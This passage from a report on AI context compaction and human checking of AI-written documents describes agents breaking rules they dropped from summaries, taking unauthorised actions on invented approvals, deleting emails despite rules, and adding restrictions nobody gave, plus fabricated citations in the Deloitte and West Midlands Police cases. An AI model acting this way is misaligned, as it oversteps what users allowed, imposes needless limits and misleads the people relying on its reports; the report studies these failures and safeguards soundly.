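An assistant that has lost a rule won't necessarily break it. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the compactions that had dropped it and 0.3% of those that had kept it. All 26 violations were of the rule on internet access, for which the rates were 1.8% and 0.9%. In the real sessions, assistants violated seven of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Violations were more common after an instruction was dropped in both comparisons, but chance could explain either difference, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropped rules cause violations.

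Compaction can't be the main cause of Claude Opus 4.6's rule violations, because in ten of the 12 runs with violations, the model broke a rule before the first compaction.

*Governance Decay* (2026) found a much clearer effect with rules the models had more reason to break. No model violated the policy when it was in the full history, but after one compaction, the violation rate across models was 30%. In a follow-up test, GLM violated the policy 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the policy was put back into the same summary. The danger therefore seems to depend on whether the assistant has a reason to do what the rule forbids. For example, an assistant waiting for three quotes has an obvious reason to email the suppliers.

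### Summaries that add rules

When AI assistants summarise their own history, they can also add permissions and restrictions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested two small models for this in simulated record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks. On new tasks, 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries contained a restriction that the record didn't support, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported approval.

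In one case, a colleague named Ben Mehta approved a change and withdrew his approval two steps later, but the summary still listed the change as approved. The agent then made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced such false approvals with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to seven in 120 runs. In a later set, they fell less, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

Vague instructions made invented restrictions more likely. The original prompt contained the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where such requirements come from, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Agents still asked for nearly all the approvals they needed.

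These errors are much rarer than lost instructions, but a false record of approval may be worse than a missing rule. An assistant that has forgotten the rule might still ask before emailing a supplier, but it has no reason to ask if its notes wrongly record the officer's approval.

### Storing instructions outside the summary

Wang and colleagues tested a way to store instructions separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for instructions meant to last and adds them to a list, which the software attaches to every new summary. Later compactions never rewrite the list, so they can't lose the instructions on it.

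The separate list captured 90 to 95% of the instructions in the three kinds of history. With it attached, gpt-oss-120b chose the acceptable response 93 to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summaries alone. Building the list took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. Asking the summariser to preserve lasting instructions was less effective. On the chat histories, it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, compared with 90.3% for the list.

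The list can miss instructions or keep outdated ones. The small model leaves out anything that might apply only to the current task, so it could miss a casual remark such as "let's hold off on Supplier C". The procedure Wang and colleagues describe adds instructions and skips duplicates, but has no step for removing an instruction the user withdraws. Unless somebody reviews the list, an old ban could remain in force after the officer has lifted it.

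Users can do much the same by hand if their assistant reads a file of standing instructions. Anthropic says Claude Code reloads a project's main instruction file after compaction, but rules that load only with particular files are lost in the summary. It advises moving any rule that must last into the main file. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for months-long projects, in which the assistant must actively reread such files at every stage, on the theory that models skim text that loads automatically. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* suggests asking, before compacting, what the next analyst would need to know.

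Even a stored rule works only if the assistant obeys it. In the inbox test, the agent could delete emails without any check by the software, and reminding the agent of the rule didn't always stop it. The purchasing officer would be safer with an assistant that can draft emails but can't send them unless a person clicks to send them.

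## How readers check AI-written documents, and which safeguards work

A person who must approve every email before an AI assistant sends it can still approve a bad one, and the same is true of reports and summaries. Most safeguards rely at some point on someone comparing the text with its source, and people often skip that comparison or do it in a way that can't reveal the error.

### Why checks miss errors

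Suppose the operations director checks a ten-point summary of the report on seals the obvious way, by looking up each point in the report. All ten are there, so the director accepts the summary. It doesn't mention that three seals leaked, so the director never looks for them. To find an omission, the director would have to start from the report and ask whether anything in it would change the decision, which takes about as long as reading the report.

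The director may also see no reason to check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study in which 22 professional analysts verified AI-generated analyses. They began by checking what the tool had done, and only asked whether the results made sense once something looked wrong. Clumsy writing in a summary gives readers that kind of warning, but current models rarely write clumsily.

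People check less when checking is hard work. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted wrong answers more often when the maze was harder to solve, and less often when a correct answer earned them more money. A director who would need 30 minutes to check a three-minute summary, and who gets no reward for doing so, may likewise accept its errors.

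A document with many readers may get less checking than a document with one, because each reader can assume someone else has checked it. The director expects purchasing to have checked the report, and purchasing may trust it because every figure has a link. These assumptions are reasonable in a well-run company, so it is hard to notice when they are all wrong.

### What people report about their own checking

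*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI in knowledge work. They described 936 tasks from their jobs and reported whether they had thought critically about each one, for instance by comparing the AI's output with outside sources. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

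This doesn't show that confidence makes people careless, because people who check often will find mistakes and may lose confidence, while people who use AI only for easy tasks may be right to trust it. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, also gave participants examples of critical thinking before asking about it, which may have helped them remember more of it. The obstacles participants named, which are easier to interpret, included time pressure, a belief that checking wasn't part of the job, and not knowing the subject well enough to improve the answer. A director who joined last year might face all three with a report on seals.

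*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) introduces a questionnaire that measures how critically people approach what AI produces. People with higher scores checked AI output more often and in more ways, and they judged facts more accurately. They also tended to use AI more, so heavy users aren't necessarily careless.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults by Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, a non-profit that produces public-service advertising. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. They may still check very little at work, because someone who looks up one answer in twenty can truthfully say "some of the time", and only 46% of the sample used generative AI for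 work at all. Google has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI products, but the finding that 70% of people think AI makes mistakes at least sometimes does not obviously promote them.

Headlines give conflicting impressions of how much workers check AI output. *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'* (Hale, 2026) described employees supervising AI to make sure it does its job. In October, *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (Cawley, 2026) suggested an even larger burden. Ten days later, *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that barely any workers verify what AI tells them. All three could be true if workers fix the wording and layout of AI text without checking its facts. But headlines alone can't show how often people check, because the answer depends on whom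 a survey asked, what it counted as checking and who paid for it.

### Experiments on overreliance

Overreliance means acting on AI output that the user should have checked or rejected. Experiments can measure it better than surveys can, because the experimenters know which of the AI's answers are wrong.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews one of the studies closest to office work, a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group. Some of the consultants had to recommend a strategy for a fictional company. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70% of those who used GPT-4. The consultants had the notes, so they could have caught the mistake. GPT-4 is now very old, and a current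 model might well solve the case, but a better model could also give people less reason to open the notes.

Asking an AI to explain its answers does not reliably prevent overreliance. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* covers experiments which found that explanations can make people rely on an AI more, whether or not it is right. Making people think about the task first works better. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Those who had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed bad advice less often than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so software companies have little commercial reason to offer them.

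A director could do something similar without special software by writing down, before opening a summary, what would rule out the recommended supplier. If the note includes "leaks in the cold" and the summary doesn't mention cold, the director knows what to look up. The experiment studied meal choices, so it is only weak evidence that this would work for choosing suppliers.

### The Deloitte report

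In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, for instance by pausing their payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed a reference to a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, quotes Rudge as saying that the book's title "sounded preposterous" because it was outside Crawford's field. Rudge spotted this first error because he knew Crawford's work, and a reader from another field would have taken the reference for an ordinary footnote.

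On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors in Deloitte's report, according to correspondence the department later released. Deloitte had cited two nonexistent books by Crawford on six pages, cited an article by another academic that didn't appear to exist, and given a real article the wrong title. Further emails from the department show that the journalist also asked about the report's court cases five days later. Tadros and Karp (2025) write in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte attributed an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment to two paragraphs that the judgment doesn't contain.

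Deloitte had used AI to analyse computer code, which Australia's employment department had agreed to, and also to complete and format citations and summarise a legal case. It confirmed to the finance department that the tools used for the citations and case summary had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without mentioning AI as the cause.

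Deloitte's revised report disclosed the use of AI, but its covering letter describes that disclosure as a record of the agreed work on code. Rudge read the disclosure as a confession that AI had done the core analysis. The correspondence doesn't support that reading, though it is understandable because the letter lists no disclosure of the citation work that had probably caused the trouble. To be useful, a disclosure has to identify which parts of a document AI produced.

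The main failure was in the review before delivery. Deloitte (2025) admitted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department missed the errors too, but it had paid for independent assurance, so it had some reason not to repeat the work. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract value reported by CFO Dive.

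Deloitte and the department both stood by the recommendations, while Rudge argued that they could no longer be trusted. False references don't prove that a recommendation is wrong. But the journalist also complained in the query that Deloitte had used the mistitled article to justify software design principles, when its author was arguing against overly restrictive welfare conditions. If the journalist was right, correcting the title would have left a misleading citation in place.

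### The football ban

The British case concerned a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, the city council's safety advisory group, a panel that includes the police, decided that Maccabi fans should not attend. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, found that West Midlands Police had given the group false information, some of it from Microsoft Copilot.

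Six days before the ban, a senior officer wrote to the group's chair about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. The officer claimed that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. The committee attributes some of the letter's claims to an AI search, but doesn't say which. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) compared the police's account with Dutch evidence. The person in the water was a Maccabi supporter, whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown into a canal. The force already had the official Dutch reports confirming this.

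The group met again on 24 October to reconsider the ban. For that meeting, the police wrote a longer paper that mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023. No such match had taken place, and a member of the force told inspectors that Copilot had invented it. The police first mentioned the match to the group in this paper, eight days after the ban. But Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate, thought the paper's inaccuracies would already have been in the police commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The group's chair also had the earlier letter by then. The risk of disorder was real, though, and the police had other evidence for it, so nobody can say whether the group would have decided differently without AI.

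Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the paper and traced only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. The paper put the number of police deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, while Dutch commanders told inspectors it was 1,200. The chief constable later called the higher figure a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment. Officers are less likely to be suspicious of an invented match if it fits what they already believe.

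The force's intelligence unit should have validated the paper, but some of the material never went through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in writing the paper. According to the Home Affairs Committee, the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. Finding the origin of the West Ham error took months. The chief constable first attributed it to "social media scraping" and then to a Google search, before correcting the record in January 2026. The committee accepted that he hadn't intentionally misled it.

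As with Deloitte, outsiders noticed what the organisation had missed. *The Sunday Times* obtained a copy of the paper and asked the Dutch police about it. The force could have asked them before sending the paper. In both cases, a single AI step, rather than a long chain of summaries, was enough to introduce a false statement, which people then passed on.

### When a check is worth the time

Checking everything would cost more than the mistakes it prevents. Let d be the share of errors that a check catches, p the probability of an error, L the cost of an error and C the cost of the check. The check pays if

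d × p × L > C

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of summaries contain an error that would mislead the reader. Reading the full report takes 30 minutes and catches 90% of these errors. Looking up only the claim the decision depends on takes five minutes and catches 40%. The table shows the average time each check saves, before subtracting the time the check takes.

| Cost of acting on the error | Full reading (30 minutes) | Quick check (5 minutes) |
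|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 20 hours | 22 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 hours | 108 minutes | 48 minutes |

If an error would waste two hours, neither check is worthwhile, and the reader should accept the risk. At 20 hours, only the quick check is worthwhile. At 100 hours, both are, but the full reading saves more time, a net 78 minutes compared with 43 for the quick check. Readers should therefore decide how carefully to read by how much time an error would waste, but office workers probably go more by the length of the document and how busy they are.

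The formula also shows how assumptions about other readers discourage checking. In the 100-hour case, suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a colleague has already read the full report and corrected any errors found. The chance that an error remains is then

0.02 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.56%

A second full reading would take 30 minutes and save only 30 minutes on average, so the reader is right to skip it if the 80% estimate is correct. But if twelve readers all reason this way and none of them has checked, they all skip a check that would have saved 108 minutes.

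Naming one person to check solves this, and checking takes much less time if everyone uses the same summary. A colleague can check one shared summary in 30 minutes, whereas twelve readers who each generate their own have twelve texts that could be wrong in different ways. In the example from the start of the report, the check raises the total time for writing and reading from 46 minutes to 76, compared with 6 hours 10 minutes if everyone read the full document.

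*Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for university study materials. A model writes the materials from the course's own documents, a named expert checks them, and students see a label disclosing both steps. The paper points out that verification moves work to somebody else rather than removing it, and that universities tend not to record this work. If a company names a checker but gives that person no time for the job, the checker will probably sign off on documents without checking them.

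The checker can also spend more time on the kinds of claims that AI gets wrong most. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking every reference that a model generates, but only a quarter of the facts that a tool extracts directly from a paper. This is teaching advice, not a trial result. Checking a quarter of the facts gives a fair idea of a document's quality but can easily miss an isolated mistake. If four of the 40 facts in a table are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them 70% of the time. If only one is wrong, the sample will miss it 75% of the time.

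Checking every reference would probably have been worth the cost to Deloitte. If its report had 200 references, each took three minutes to look up, and the reviewer's time cost A$300 an hour, the check would have cost A$3,000. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, so a check that caught every invented reference would have been worth doing if the chance of such an error was above about 3%. This estimate leaves out the damage to Deloitte's reputation.

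### Links to source passages

Readers can check claims faster when each one links to its source passage. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes how Elicit, a research tool, shows retrieved passages that closely match each answer, so users don't have to search the whole document. This lowers C in the formula, perhaps from several minutes to a few seconds per claim.

Studies of how sources affect readers have had mixed results. In a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on a model's incorrect answers when those answers came with sources. Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones, but trusted the answers less when they checked the citations.

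The results are compatible because Kim and colleagues measured whether people used wrong answers, while Ding and colleagues measured how much people said they trusted the answers. Links help readers who open them but may falsely reassure those who don't. Neither result shows whether links would make staff check more or less often, so an office that adds them should measure how many people click.

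The linked documents also have to support the claims. In the research-agent tests described earlier, about half of one agent's cited documents didn't. Even perfect links can't reveal an omission. Suppose three quarters of the harmful errors in a company's summaries are omissions and the rest are false statements. A link check that catches 90% of false statements would then catch only 0.9 × 25% = 22.5% of the harmful errors.

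### Returning to the original and stating constraints

Making every summary from the original, rather than from an earlier summary, prevents losses from accumulating. Theory and model experiments support this. In one experiment, a small model recalled far more facts from an archive than from repeatedly rewritten notes. Those experiments didn't involve office staff, who may not have permission to open the original or know where it is. A link at the top of every summary would solve the problem of finding the original.

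Even a summary made directly from the original can drop a decisive caveat. As described earlier, a prompt that asks for qualifiers made summaries of company filings less likely to change decisions, but about a fifth of the decisions still changed. For a decision like the choice of seal supplier, somebody still needs to read the relevant part of the report.

A fixed list of constraints attached to every request addresses a different failure, in which the model isn't told that the company has rejected Supplier B. There is good evidence that models follow rules included in their input. In the computer tasks described earlier, agents nearly always complied when their instructions were complete, and usually didn't when the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Storing instructions outside an assistant's summary also worked well. But these tests used simulated tasks and histories, and they don't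 show whether a purchasing department would keep such a list up to date.

Someone needs to be responsible for removing old entries from the list, or it will exclude Supplier B long after the supplier has passed a new audit. The list should also be short, because models meet a smaller share of requirements when given more of them. A purchasing list of eight rejected suppliers, with the reason for each rejection, would be more useful than forty pages of company policy.

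### Disclosing AI use and prompts

After the football case, the police inspectorate recommended that members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used AI and that a person verify all AI-generated material, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). These recommendations have not yet been tested in a trial.

A general label such as "AI helped write this document" gives readers little to act on. Respondents to the survey by Kelley and colleagues disliked general warnings about AI mistakes and preferred advice to check the results. More specific information can help. In experiments by Ángel Alexander Cabrera and colleagues (2023), people who were told where an AI tended to fail were better at spotting its mistakes. With a label such as "AI completed the footnotes", Deloitte's client would have known which part to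 check.

Disclosing the prompt would go further. If the purchasing officer attached it to the report, a colleague could quickly see that the prompt didn't mention Supplier B. If the officer had expanded five notes into eight pages, readers could read the notes instead. The case for disclosing prompts rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Disclosure would work best with short prompts, because after an hour with an assistant, the full exchange may be longer than the report.

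Managers also trusted workers' reported hours much less when they knew AI had written the work, so voluntary disclosure penalises honest employees. Requiring everyone to disclose, in a company that openly encourages AI use, would penalise them less, because managers' trust fell less when the company encouraged AI use.

### Length limits and bans

A length limit caps how much a writer can give colleagues to read, and it may also reduce false confidence. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. That experiment used quiz questions, so it only indirectly supports a two-page limit on business reports.

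A length limit can backfire if the writer meets it by asking a model to shorten a ten-page draft, because this adds another round of summarizing and the model may cut the caveats first. The limit would be safer if writers had to choose the main points themselves and the section on limitations didn't count toward the length.

Some employers have banned AI-written messages. Tangermann, citing *Business Insider*, reported in November 2026 that the chief executive of a technology recruiting company had forbidden staff to use AI for internal communications after receiving a flood of AI-generated Slack messages. Another chief executive, whom *Inc* didn't name, had threatened earlier in the year to fire the next person who sent unedited ChatGPT text. Both were reacting to messages that annoyed them, and neither tested whether a ban helps. A company could test a ban by introducing it in half its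 teams first and comparing how much time people in each half spend reading messages and asking what they mean.

In principle, a ban on AI-written messages makes length a sign of effort again, because long messages take time to write without AI. But it also takes away a useful tool from people who write slowly or in a second language. A ban is hard to enforce, since detection software is unreliable and employees who fear punishment will hide their use of AI. It also doesn't stop recipients from using AI to summarise messages that colleagues wrote themselves.

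West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional. But evidence to the Home Affairs Committee suggests that Copilot was already unauthorised when it produced the invented match. The new ban will make a difference only if someone asks where each claim came from before the next paper goes out.
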